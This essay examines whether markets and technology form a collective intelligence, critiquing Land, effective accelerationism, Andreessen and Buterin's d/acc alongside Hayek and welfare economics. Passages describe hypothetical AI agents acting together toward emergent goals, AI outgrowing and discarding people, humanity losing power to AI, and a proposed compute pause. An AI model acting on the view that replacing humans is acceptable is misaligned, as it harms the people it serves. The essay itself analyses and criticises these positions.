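# Whether collective intelligence emerging from markets and technology would help or harm humanity

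## What it means to call markets and technology an intelligence

Markets, investment and technology reinforce one another, because profits pay for new machines, which raise profits. Some writers treat this as a single process, often called techno-capital, and hold that it already is a kind of intelligence, or is becoming one, though no person designed or directs it. Accelerationists want to speed it up, for various reasons. Cautious writers think that without deliberate steering it will probably, or at least possibly, harm people on a large scale. Both camps use the word "intelligence", but its meaning here is not obvious.

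When a tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who use tin cut back or switch to another metal, which raises that metal's price and leads its users to look for substitutes in turn. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used this example to show how little anyone involved has to know. Tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly without being ordered to, and perhaps only a handful of them know why. They don't need to know whether a mine closed or someone found a profitable new use for tin, because the sensible response is the same. Hayek thought the result resembles what one mind might have worked out if it had held all the information, though he granted that the adjustment is probably never perfect. The example raises the question of whether a market can be called intelligent when no individual in it worked out the result.

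### Beating the best member

There is at least one modest sense in which it is. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to achieve what its best member could not achieve alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the condition as an inequality, which they take from earlier research on human groups:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is what member $i$ produces on task $x$ when working alone, $\mathcal{I}$ is the pattern of interaction (who sees whose output, and what they do with it), and $g$ is what the group produces. The group's output and the members' outputs must be measured on a common scale. The comparison is with the best member rather than the average one, so a committee that defers to its cleverest person does not pass. Size alone does not help either, because $n$ members who never look at each other's work are only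 $n$ individuals. Li and colleagues tested AI agents on a platform with over two million of them, and the agents did worse than single leading models.

The tin market passes the test if the task is to redistribute the world's tin after a mine closes, because no trader knows every use of tin and even the best trader would do badly alone. But the test is fairly easy to pass, since four people carrying a piano also outdo the strongest of them. Li and colleagues, who wanted to detect intelligence that arises spontaneously, add a condition that would exclude many such cases: the group must have no hierarchy or protocol laid down in advance. That condition is too strict for economies, since firms rely on hierarchy and commodity exchanges on detailed rules. It seems better to drop it and accept that the test measures achievement, which may or may not involve anything like thought. The result also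 depends on the task, $x$ in the formula. A group can pass on one task and fail on the next, so a claim that the market is a collective intelligence needs to specify the task.

### Processing, pursuing and having a mind

People who call an economy intelligent may be claiming that it processes information, that it pursues goals, or that it is a mind. Each claim needs different evidence.

The tin case supports the claim that the economy processes information, since the market turns scattered facts about mines and factories into a price that buyers can act on. The claim that the economy pursues something is stronger. It means that the economy's results keep moving in some direction, even after a disturbance, so that attributing a goal to it helps to predict them. A library catalogue processes information but has no such goal. Calling the economy a mind means that it understands, intends or has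 a point of view, and holding to a target isn't enough to show this, since a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without understanding anything.

Much writing on the subject conflates different claims. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang argued that the superintelligent machines people fear sound a lot like modern capitalism. The blogger Scott Alexander disliked Chiang's article but accepted part of the comparison in his reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He described capitalism as a process that optimises for money, as evolution optimises for reproductive fitness and politics for electability. This comparison concerns what each process pursues, and a process can pursue something without having a mind, as evolution does when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

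*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how a system can pursue a goal without having a mind. It calls a behaviour emergent when a system of interacting parts shows it, no part shows it alone, and it is more than the sum of the parts' contributions. Emergent agency has two components, capabilities and goals, which can appear separately. The paper's model case is a termite mound. Building the mound is an emergent capability because a colony can do it and a single termite cannot. It is also an emergent goal, because describing the colony as trying to build a mound predicts its behaviour rather well, though it would be odd to describe a single termite that way. This reasoning follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that one should ascribe a goal to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The rule is not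 meant to settle whether the system has inner experience.

Hammond and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, meaning AI systems that act over many steps toward a goal. Separate narrow tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design dangerous compounds by trial and error. Moderation bots on a social network, each set only to raise engagement or remove unwelcome posts, might together push users' politics in one direction. Both examples are hypothetical, and Hammond and colleagues call this part of their report speculative. In February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, although simple robots modelled on termites had already built structures without central control.

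The tin market has the emergent capability, but its goal is harder to establish. Observers might variously say that it tends to satisfy buyers in proportion to what they can pay, to maximise profit, or to grow. These descriptions predict much the same response to a small shock to the tin supply, but they predict different outcomes in other cases, such as when a firm can profit by misleading its customers. The claim that the market has a particular goal remains unproven until someone shows that one description predicts better than the others, and better than simply watching what buyers and sellers do.

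### Markets as AI, and AI as a kind of market

Two well-developed comparisons between markets and AI run in opposite directions. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, treats all three as forms of artificial intelligence. He starts from ordinary usage: people tend to call something intelligent when it takes in information, processes it in a way they cannot easily follow, and produces a decision or other output worth more than the input. They dismiss a process that everyone understands as mere computation. Markets fit this description, and Danzig remarks that nobody would need them if they were predictable.

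Danzig then argues that the three systems also work alike. Each reduces the world to narrow, standard inputs: prices in a market, ticked boxes in a government office, pixels in an image classifier. Each finds patterns in those inputs without a theory of what causes them. Standard inputs let the systems work quickly and widely but leave out whatever does not fit, which is why he finds them "remarkably smart and remarkably stupid". The economist Brad DeLong similarly describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" systems in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), though he grants that they are not AI in the sense of neural networks.

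People once found markets and bureaucracies alien and dehumanising, but over generations most stopped noticing them. Danzig expects the same to happen with machines. He also expects the claim that machines are value-neutral to fail. Enthusiasts made the same claim about markets and bureaucracies until harms and hidden values came to light and regulation followed. His most pressing worry is what existing markets and bureaucracies will do with machine intelligence. By his figure, machines already initiated about three-quarters of American stock trading.

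Danzig acknowledges that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder and that a definition is justified by its usefulness. He has therefore proposed a classification, which cannot show that markets pursue anything, and he quotes a description of them as "mindless and purposeless". Part of his comparison between markets and machines has also weakened since 2022, when he held that machines only correlate and that only humans have insight into causes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among the products of AI runs hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A proof is not a causal theory, but correlation alone poorly describes how anyone arrives at a proof. A price still contains no theory of anything. If machines are becoming less like markets in this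 respect, the history of markets becomes a worse guide to machines.

Danzig treats markets as a form of AI. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also compare the two in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), but they treat AI as a social technology like markets and conclude that it is less of an agent than people suppose. They describe a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, as a compressed summary of what many people have written, much as a price summarises what people know about production and what they want. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Both kinds of summary are lossy, meaning that they drop information that nobody can recover from the summary alone.

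Summaries such as prices and economic indicators lose information, and those losses do damage. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the instabilities building up in housing. Prices may also omit externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the trade that causes them, such as the harm from carbon emissions. These failures can be explained without supposing that markets have intentions. Farrell and colleagues suggest that people imagine such intentions because large social mechanisms are hard to think about and stories with characters are easy. A market would have nothing to summarise without humans who perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and come up with new goals.

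If they are right, techno-capital has no wishes for anyone to obey or fear, and the argument becomes an older political one about who gains, who loses, and which institutions could limit the harm. They point out that deposit insurance and securities regulation took sustained effort to create, which is closer to the cautious position than to the accelerationist one. But their case depends on humans doing the perceiving and choosing, and a market whose buyers and sellers are software may behave differently. Their case also concerns large models as they stood in early 2025, and they allow that future systems could be more like agents. Hammond and colleagues, writing at about the same time, reported that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets, though such groups were still rare.

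### The objection that markets and firms are not minds

Farrell and Shalizi, who co-wrote the *Science* article, make the point more strongly in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that markets and bureaucracies lack "anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality", and they count the self-aware, all-devouring market imagined by the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land as a myth. In a tin market, for example, the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, and neither of them planned the price they settle on. A firm looks more like a single agent, since it has a board and a strategy, but its managers, owners and staff want different things, and what the firm does depends partly on how their quarrels turn out.

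The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished superintelligence of speed (the same thinking, done faster), of quality (better thinking) and of collectives (many minds joined together). AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations nearest to the collective kind, but only "in a limited sense", because Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group. Genewein and colleagues set a similar bar, drawing on a measure that defines intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks. On their informal definition, a superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Large human organisations cannot meet this definition because they are the standard a superintelligence must exceed. The definition also excludes AlphaGo, the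 program that plays Go better than any human, because it does only one thing. A market that allocates tin very well but cannot read an X-ray would be excluded for the same reason.

Someone who considers markets intelligent can point out that they get X-rays read all the time by paying radiologists, but the radiologist's skill then limits how well the X-rays are read. A firm or a market can go far beyond its best member when different people can do different parts of a task, as in building an airliner, which no single person could do. Adding people helps much less when one person has to understand the whole problem.

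The objection seems decisive against the claim that present markets are minds, if only because nobody has offered good evidence that they are. It is much weaker against the claim that they pursue something. Evolution has no unified intention either, and a process with no mind can still move steadily in a direction that is bad for people. The cautious position therefore survives the objection, but an accelerationist who wants people to defer to the purposes of capital has to show much more than that markets move in some direction. The objection is also about markets as they are now. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, and one form they suggest such collectives might take is self-organisation through market-like competition.

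### Three questions, and a disagreement about "good"

An economy, an institution or an AI system is aligned to the degree that it produces what the people who live with it want, whether or not it has a mind. Alignment is a property of the whole system, and obedient parts don't guarantee it. Hammond and colleagues note that even AI agents faithful to their separate owners can end up in conflict if the owners' interests diverge. For example, ten factories on one river could each be run by software that does exactly what its owner says, and together they could still pollute the river.

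The dispute comes down to three questions. Does a collective intelligence of this kind exist, or arise when enough people or machines trade with one another? What does it steer toward? And is that good for people? Answering one question does not answer the others. Markets might solve problems no person could and still have no settled direction, or their direction might suit people well under some conditions and badly under others. Researchers can use a laboratory market to test in an afternoon whether a group outperforms its members, but they can hardly use one to learn where an economy drifts over a century.

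The word "good" is also ambiguous. On one view, it means human welfare, or how well people's lives go. Output, economic growth and gross domestic product are at most rough indicators of welfare. Others, among them Land and some adherents of effective accelerationism (e/acc, a movement founded in 2022 that favours unrestricted technological and market growth), also value intelligence as such, whether or not it is human.

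A thought experiment by Alexander shows how far apart these views can be. In *Ascended Economy*, he imagines that automation takes over workers' jobs and then the running of corporations, until the economy expands without people, mining resources to build weapons to conquer territory that holds more resources. He calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", and admits that he probably went too far. By the standard of human welfare, such an economy is a total failure, whatever it produces. Someone who values intelligence as such would ask how much of it the economy contained, and would object that calling the economy "pointless" assumes that intelligence has no value in itself. Evidence about wages, life expectancy or the economy's ingenuity would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides value different things.

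## The accelerationist arguments for letting it run

Accelerationists share little beyond the wish to speed up technological and economic change, and their arguments combine forecasts, value judgments and claims about how little governments know. Most people who call for faster technology expect humans to benefit, but Nick Land expects something much like the economy in Alexander's thought experiment, which grows without people, and he does not see their absence as a flaw.

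### Land on capital as artificial intelligence

Land was teaching at the University of Warwick in 1994 when he gave a talk called "Meltdown", which contains his best-known sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The text, now in the collection *Fanged Noumena*, reads more like cyberpunk fiction than philosophy. It describes a "technocapital singularity" that captures the Earth, in which trade and technology speed each other up until social order breaks down.

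Land also makes an economic argument. A firm's accounts list human work as a wage cost, so the firm always has a reason to replace people wherever machines are cheaper. In Land's account, machinery has become more deeply involved in work, as workers went from operating pedals and levers, to keeping time with a production line, to working inside artificial environments that capture even their small adjustments for commercial use. The process constrains the owners of capital too, because they get rich from it only while they maximise profit, which leaves less and less room for unproductive spending. Land concludes that capital keeps its human features only because it is still underdeveloped, and that man is "a problem, drag" for it to overcome.

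Twenty years later, in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) called that identity the one question behind all his work. "Teleological" refers to ends, so the claim is that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end and are fundamentally one process. His evidence was that researchers and advocates of deregulation had similar ideas about control. Researchers had got useful behaviour out of simple robots bolted together, and out of almost random circuits, with nobody in control. Advocates of deregulation held that society advances best without control. Both groups talked of spontaneous order and self-organisation, and new versions of the idea kept appearing in both fields.

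Describing two things in the same terms is weak evidence that they are identical. Ant colonies and commodity exchanges both organise themselves, but nobody infers that they will end up the same. Land ended by asking whether capitalism and AI can usefully be separated, and it seems that they can. Markets existed for thousands of years before computers, and governments funded university research on AI for decades. Firms now pay for much of the most advanced AI, but this shows only that capitalism produces AI, which hardly anyone disputes.

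Land's later essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes modern history as positive feedback between commerce and industry, in which each change causes more of the same. Unlike a thermostat, which keeps a room near a set temperature, the loop has no target beyond its own growth, so Land calls it nihilistic. He describes mankind as "its temporary host, not its master". He also argues that as events speed up, institutions have less time to deliberate, and by the time people agree to act it is too late.

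The loop is real, but positive feedback usually reaches a limit, as an epidemic does when too few people are left to infect. Land gives no reason to think that the commercial loop is an exception, or that people cannot lower its limit.

His thesis is also hard to test, because the same essay says that anything that consistently speeds society up is "by essence" capital. *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Land, reads the identity as close to a tautology, like saying that capitalism is capitalism. Suppose a military laboratory built the first superintelligence without investors or customers. Land could call the laboratory capital, and the case would not show whether markets lead to superintelligence. History offers little help either. As Epoch Magazine points out, Land treats trade, law and finance as surface effects of a deeper runaway process, and historians have records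 only of those effects.

### The same forecast, a different valuation

Land doesn't promise that acceleration will benefit people. In October 2025 he told Sobchak that it "isn't progress" and that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that don't apply (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*). *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a *New Yorker* article that the site Kritik Bakış reposted, describes a party in San Francisco where he spoke to AI workers a few months later. The musician Grimes asked him whether people could direct the machines toward human ends or whether AI would simply eat the universe. He predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful.

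Many cautious writers would accept most of this forecast. They too think competition could push people aside, but they treat that as a reason to intervene. Land disagrees with them about whether the outcome is bad, though he sometimes declines to judge it. When his interviewer in Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* remarked that being for or against the process isn't really the point, Land agreed. That is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm in San Francisco for "holy, holy, holy capitalism". *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on his concept of capital, calls his relation to the process "ecstasy", which seems more accurate than neutrality.

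He also told Sobchak that the only agency people have left is to cooperate with what is happening rather than resist it. Even if what is happening is inevitable, that does not support his advice. People who know a flood is coming may still build a wall to gain a day, and whether the day is worth the effort depends on what they value.

### The e/acc argument in seven steps

Effective accelerationism adopted Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence and gave it a foundation in physics. Its founding documents include *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", and the pseudonymous bayeslord. The notes are a series of short points that, put in order, form roughly the following argument.

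1. Matter rearranges itself so as to capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Life and evolution are cases of it.
2. Intelligence is a faster version of the same process, because it lets living things recognise patterns that help them to get resources.
3. States, firms and other groups are "meta-organisms". Under capitalism they compete for resources, which typically go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole.
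4. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence. It finds energy and anything else of use and puts it into the upkeep and growth of civilisation.
5. Variance, meaning the differences between competitors, is the source of adaptation, so a more varied economy adapts faster.
6. Control from the top fails, because controllers lack information, rely on crude models and suppress variance.
7. People should follow the "will of the universe", which favours larger and smarter civilisations, and help the process along.

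None of the seven steps is directly about human welfare. The claims about matter, intelligence and variance don't mention it. The claims about meta-organisms and capitalism come closest, but the usefulness they describe is to civilisation. The failure of central control bears on welfare only if the controllers were trying to raise it. Only the final step is about what people ought to do, and it rests on valuing the growth of intelligence and civilisation in any material that can support them. Verdon and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect future generations to see attachment to the human form much as people now see the belief that the sun circles the earth.

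The argument can still sound like a promise that people will benefit, largely because it uses the word "utility." In economics, utility measures how far someone's preferences are satisfied. But in the notes, matter extracts "utility" from its environment long before anyone exists to have preferences, so the word there must mean whatever helps a thing persist and multiply. A market that delivers utility only in this second sense may do nothing for people, and could even grow at their expense.

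### From physics to the will of the universe

England's work builds on a result in statistical physics, the Crooks relation, which compares a process with the same process in reverse. For a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature,

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{backward})} = e^{\Delta S/k_B}$$

Here $P(\text{forward})$ is the probability that the system follows a particular path from its starting state, and $P(\text{backward})$ is the probability that it retraces that path from the end state. $\Delta S$ is the entropy that the forward path adds to the surroundings, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Because $k_B$ is tiny, even a modest amount of entropy makes the ratio enormous. For example, a dropped egg warms the floor slightly as it breaks, and it never reassembles itself.

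*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* goes further and claims that the universe "exponentially" favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The relation does contain an exponential, but it compares a path with its own reversal, not two different futures. Ranking futures also requires knowing how stable each outcome is and how easily matter can reach it from its present state. A tank of petrol would produce far more entropy by burning today than by standing in a garage, yet it can stand there for months. Dissipative adaptation may well help explain how some kinds of matter organise themselves when an outside source keeps supplying energy. Extending it to civilisations requires an argument, and Verdon and bayeslord offer no calculation for an economy.

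Even if the tendency did hold for civilisations, England's physics would describe what tends to happen without implying anything about what is good. A reader commenting on the notes illustrated this with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but instead tells her that the will of the universe is for her body's nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to return to the ecosystem. He may be right about the nutrients, but no patient would accept that as a reason to go untreated.

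An e/acc supporter might answer that fighting such a strong tendency is futile, whatever one thinks of it. But then the movement is unnecessary, since a future that the universe favours exponentially will arrive without help. If people can delay that future, the movement needs a reason why they shouldn't, and the physics doesn't provide one.

Verdon and bayeslord value what they call "the light of consciousness/intelligence", as many other people do. By that standard, the worst outcome would be a universe full of capable machines that experience nothing. They dismiss this worry in one sentence, asserting without argument that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. That would follow if consciousness made a system more capable or let it run on less energy, but nobody has shown that it does either. Elsewhere they posit,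 also without argument, that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, which would remove the danger. If both guesses are wrong, competition could produce an economy with no conscious beings in it, which would be "pointless", to use Alexander's word, even by e/acc's own standard.

### Variance and adaptation

The claim about variance rests on a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* paraphrase it as follows: the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple economic analogue shows the logic. Let firm $i$ have a share $p_i$ of the market and a growth rate $r_i$, and let $\bar r$ be the average growth rate, weighted by share. A firm that grows faster than average gains share at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. If every firm's own growth rate stays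 constant, the average changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_i r_i\,p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = \operatorname{Var}(r)$$

There is some truth in the claim that variety speeds up adaptation. If half the market grows at 2 per cent a year and half at 6 per cent, average growth starts at 4 per cent and initially rises by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms gain market share. If the two halves grow at 0 and 8 per cent instead, the average starts at the same level but initially rises four times as fast.

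Fisher's theorem is narrower than the paraphrase. It concerns additive genetic variance, the part of the variation that parents pass to offspring through the summed effects of single genes. This excludes differences due to luck and advantages that depend on a rare combination of genes. A firm's success often comes from luck or a rare combination of traits, so rivals can copy its office layout and still miss whatever made it succeed.

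The theorem also describes only the effect of selection in a fixed environment. The example therefore assumes that growth rates stay constant, but in a real market they change. A firm that grows by taking its rivals' customers has fewer left to take each year, and every new product changes which products are profitable. Fisher thought that the environment keeps getting worse for a species, partly because its competitors are improving too, so its average fitness may not rise at all.

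Selection also works by discarding failures, which is useful only if someone survives to benefit. Other restaurants can learn from the one in a thousand that poisons its customers, but if one experiment in a thousand can ruin everybody, more variety means more of those experiments, and nobody is left to adapt after one goes wrong. The formula also predicts a rise only in average growth, so a tobacco company growing at 8 per cent raises the average and a hospital growing at 2 per cent lowers it, regardless of their effects on people's health.

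### What central controllers cannot know

The best e/acc reply to critics, which doesn't rely on physics, is that central controllers know too little. Verdon and bayeslord argue that a government sees only part of a system that keeps changing, and that information loses accuracy as it passes up a hierarchy. Even a state that watched everyone all the time would have to fit what it saw into models that humans can understand, and they think such models are hopeless for steering anything as complex as an economy. Hierarchies are also fragile, because corruption at the top harms the whole structure. Hayek's tin market is a small example of the knowledge problem, since no ministry could have told every manufacturer how much tin to save.

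Given this argument, anyone who wants to steer should have to explain how they would know which way to turn. The argument is persuasive against detailed planning but weaker against general rules, because a government can tax a pollutant, or make firms pay for the injuries they cause, without knowing how any particular firm should be run. The notes also contrast an adaptive system with a static one, but laws can change, and some expire unless a legislature renews them.

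If an economy is too chaotic for a regulator to predict, it is also too chaotic for accelerationists to predict that it will turn out well. The notes openly refer to "having faith" in the process. Someone without that faith could accept all the notes' claims about ignorance and conclude that people should go slowly wherever a mistake would be permanent.

### Andreessen's promise to people

Marc Andreessen, a prominent Silicon Valley venture capitalist, has called Land his favourite philosopher. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 adopts the term "techno-capital" but predicts nearly the opposite of what Land does. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, it describes a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation that spirals upward without end. Comparative advantage, in his account, leads to more specialisation and trade, because each producer concentrates on what it gives up least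 to make. Prices fall, leaving buyers with money to spend on other things. Human wants have no limit, so entrepreneurs keep creating new products and employ unlimited numbers of people and machines to make them. He argues that falling prices benefit everyone, because everyone buys things.

Fortune (2023) also reports his claim that free markets lift people out of poverty, whereas centralised systems don't look after individuals because they don't have to. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create. These claims are about people's lives, so evidence about prices, wages and poverty can support or weaken them, but no comparable evidence could settle the e/acc argument from physics.

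The argument is weakest where it moves from lower prices to universal benefit. People need an income to buy anything, and most get theirs by working. If goods become 30 per cent cheaper while a worker's wage falls by half, the worker can buy almost 30 per cent less than before. Andreessen answers that endless wants will keep people in demand. But endless wants guarantee only that there is always more to produce, not that people will produce it, if a machine can do each new job for less than a person can live on. Andreessen groups "people and machines" together as things that entrepreneurs deploy, which leaves out the case in which entrepreneurs need only the machines.

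Andreessen does see threats to the spiral. According to Fortune, the manifesto's one mention of regulation comes in a list of enemies: corruption, regulatory capture (an industry's control over its own regulator), monopolies and cartels. This is in tension with leaving markets alone, because breaking up a cartel usually takes a state with the power to do it. He also differs from Land, who thinks the process needs no protector. Andreessen wants people to drive technology forward consciously so that the spiral continues. His position hasn't visibly changed since, and on 1 January 2026 his firm reposted the 2023 conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed how technology can improve the quality of life and support marginalised communities.

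### Speeding up and steering

People can support acceleration without supporting capitalism. Karl Marx said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would bring the social revolution sooner. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might be to go further with the movement of the market instead of withdrawing from it. A left-accelerationist essay in e-flux criticises Land for abandoning Deleuze and Guattari's advice to accelerate with care and making capitalism the ultimate agent of history.

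Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams turned this line of thought into a political programme in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They argued that capitalism now holds technology back, for instance by producing patent wars and slightly improved gadgets. They wanted the left to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and plan an economy that would free people from drudgery. One of their models was Cybersyn, a computer network that Salvador Allende's government in Chile used in the early 1970s to try to coordinate nationalised factories.

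Land replied that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial," but that follows almost entirely from his definition of capital. The American military funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, so technology can advance quickly without a market to drive it. E/acc's point about knowledge is a more serious problem for Srnicek and Williams. A planner who abolishes prices has to replace the information they carry, and Cybersyn doesn't settle whether computers can do this, because a coup ended the experiment in 1973. Land, who is not a neutral judge, thought by 2017 that left accelerationism had turned into ordinary socialist politics.

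Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, answered Andreessen in the essay "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023), which proposed a different way to steer technology, called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He developed the idea further in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He argues that where attack is easier, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or submit to a protector who stays in charge permanently.

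He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the new virus in a single breath, buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over within two months, without any central command.

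Buterin objects that even a decentralised version of e/acc offers no solution to a world that favours attackers, or to the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AI. He also objects to the cautious alternatives. He argues that central control is dangerous because the centre is often the source of the risk, and that a general slowdown would give up enormous benefits and be unstable, since whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint sometimes works, citing the limited spread of nuclear weapons so far.

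Buterin was most persuaded by a criticism from people who work on AI safety. They argued that air filters and secure software take decades to spread, while superintelligence might arrive within a few years, so it isn't enough to speed up the good technologies without slowing the dangerous ones. His 2025 essay proposes two measures in reply. The first is legal liability for harm, which would fall first on the users of an AI system but also on the firms that build it or offer it as a service, and perhaps on the owners of any equipment it hijacks. The second, for use if liability proves too weak, is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. The signatures would cover every device or none, which would make it hard to exempt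 anyone. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments tend to exempt militaries from ordinary regulation.

He admits that both measures have gaps and would help only temporarily, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The larger problem is deciding which technologies are defensive. A program that finds security flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them, and someone has to judge which use will outweigh the other. The pause also relies on the kind of central agreement he otherwise distrusts.

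Still, d/acc accounts for possible failures from which nobody recovers, which the e/acc argument about variance leaves out. Buterin also sees that markets won't pay for enough defence by themselves. Open vaccines and secure public software benefit very large groups but often lack a business model, so he has spent years designing ways to fund them. Although he is an accelerationist, he shares the cautious position that strong AI can't be assumed to turn out well by default.

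| | Expects | Values | Would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capital and AI outgrow and discard people | Inhuman intelligence, when he admits to a preference | Cooperate with the process |
| Verdon and bayeslord | Competition produces ever larger and smarter civilisations | Growth of intelligence and consciousness, human or not | Keep variance high and resist central control |
| Andreessen | Endless innovation, with falling prices that benefit everyone | Human prosperity and freedom | Free markets and push technology forward |
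| Srnicek and Williams | Capitalism holds technology back | Human emancipation, including from work | Take over the technology and plan the economy |
| Buterin | Great benefits, with a real risk of catastrophe or lost human power | Human survival, freedom and agency | Speed up defensive tools, impose liability and prepare a pause |

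## What economic theory says about when markets serve human welfare

Andreessen's claim that free markets benefit everyone and the e/acc claim that central controllers know too little both have roots in twentieth-century economics. The argument about knowledge comes from Hayek's 1945 essay. The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu put into their modern form in the 1950s, give conditions under which competitive markets leave no gains from trade unused. Accelerationists can cite both the essay and the theorems, but neither establishes that free markets benefit everyone.

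### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Hayek argued that no single mind ever has all the knowledge needed to find the best use of resources. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and what each of them knows is incomplete and often contradicts what others believe. He accepted that the problem would be one of pure logic if one mind knew everybody's preferences, every resource and every method of production.

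Much of the knowledge an economy relies on concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or whose skills are going to waste, and is different from the scientific knowledge a committee of experts might have. Hayek's examples include the shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, and the estate agent who knows about little except temporary opportunities. Such knowledge matters because conditions keep changing, so a government can't just draw up one good plan and stick to it.

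A planner can't collect this knowledge by asking for reports, because people would have to turn it into statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A builder, for example, can't use a figure for the national stock of roof tiles to find a yard with tiles that match. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

But the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, and his decisions have to fit with everyone else's. Prices supply the information he lacks by condensing into one number how scarce a thing is relative to everything else, so a producer can watch a few prices much as an engineer watches a few dials. Hayek added that even an all-knowing planner would need such numbers to avoid recalculating the whole economy after every small change.

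Hayek was replying to the economist Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism. Hayek's mentor, Ludwig von Mises, had argued that socialism also lacked incentives. As Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* explains, Hayek's argument holds even if incentives are no problem, because a planner who worked tirelessly for the public good would still lack the information.

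Hayek's argument gives a strong reason to think that prices coordinate people better than a central office working from statistics, but it doesn't prove that central planning must fail. His objection was about collecting knowledge, and faster computers help mainly with calculation. However, phones and sensors now record many things that only people on the spot knew in 1945, and how much they still miss is an empirical question.

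The argument also leaves open whether the ends that people pursue are good. Hayek defined the economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Either a maker of surgical instruments or a maker of land mines can bid up the price of tin, and other users will use less without knowing which one did. The price reflects only what someone will pay, so people need some other way to judge whether the new use of tin does any good.

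### The two welfare theorems

Hayek had doubts about the kind of mathematics behind the welfare theorems. He called equilibrium analysis a useful preliminary, but complained that it assumed away the main problem of how people with partial knowledge arrive at a solution. The theorems describe where trading ends but don't explain how traders get there.

The first theorem concerns Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no possible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the theorem, competitive trading leads to such an outcome if several assumptions hold:

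- *Complete markets.* Everything that matters to people has a price, including protection against future risks. This fails if a weaver can't buy insurance against the day when a machine replaces her.
- *No externalities.* All the costs and benefits of a trade fall on the people who agree to it. Smoke from a factory breaks this condition.
- *No market power.* No single buyer or seller can move the price, as the only employer in a town can.
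- *Adequate information.* Buyers and sellers know what they are trading, so nobody hides a fault in a used car.
- *Stable preferences.* What people want doesn't depend on what the market does to them.

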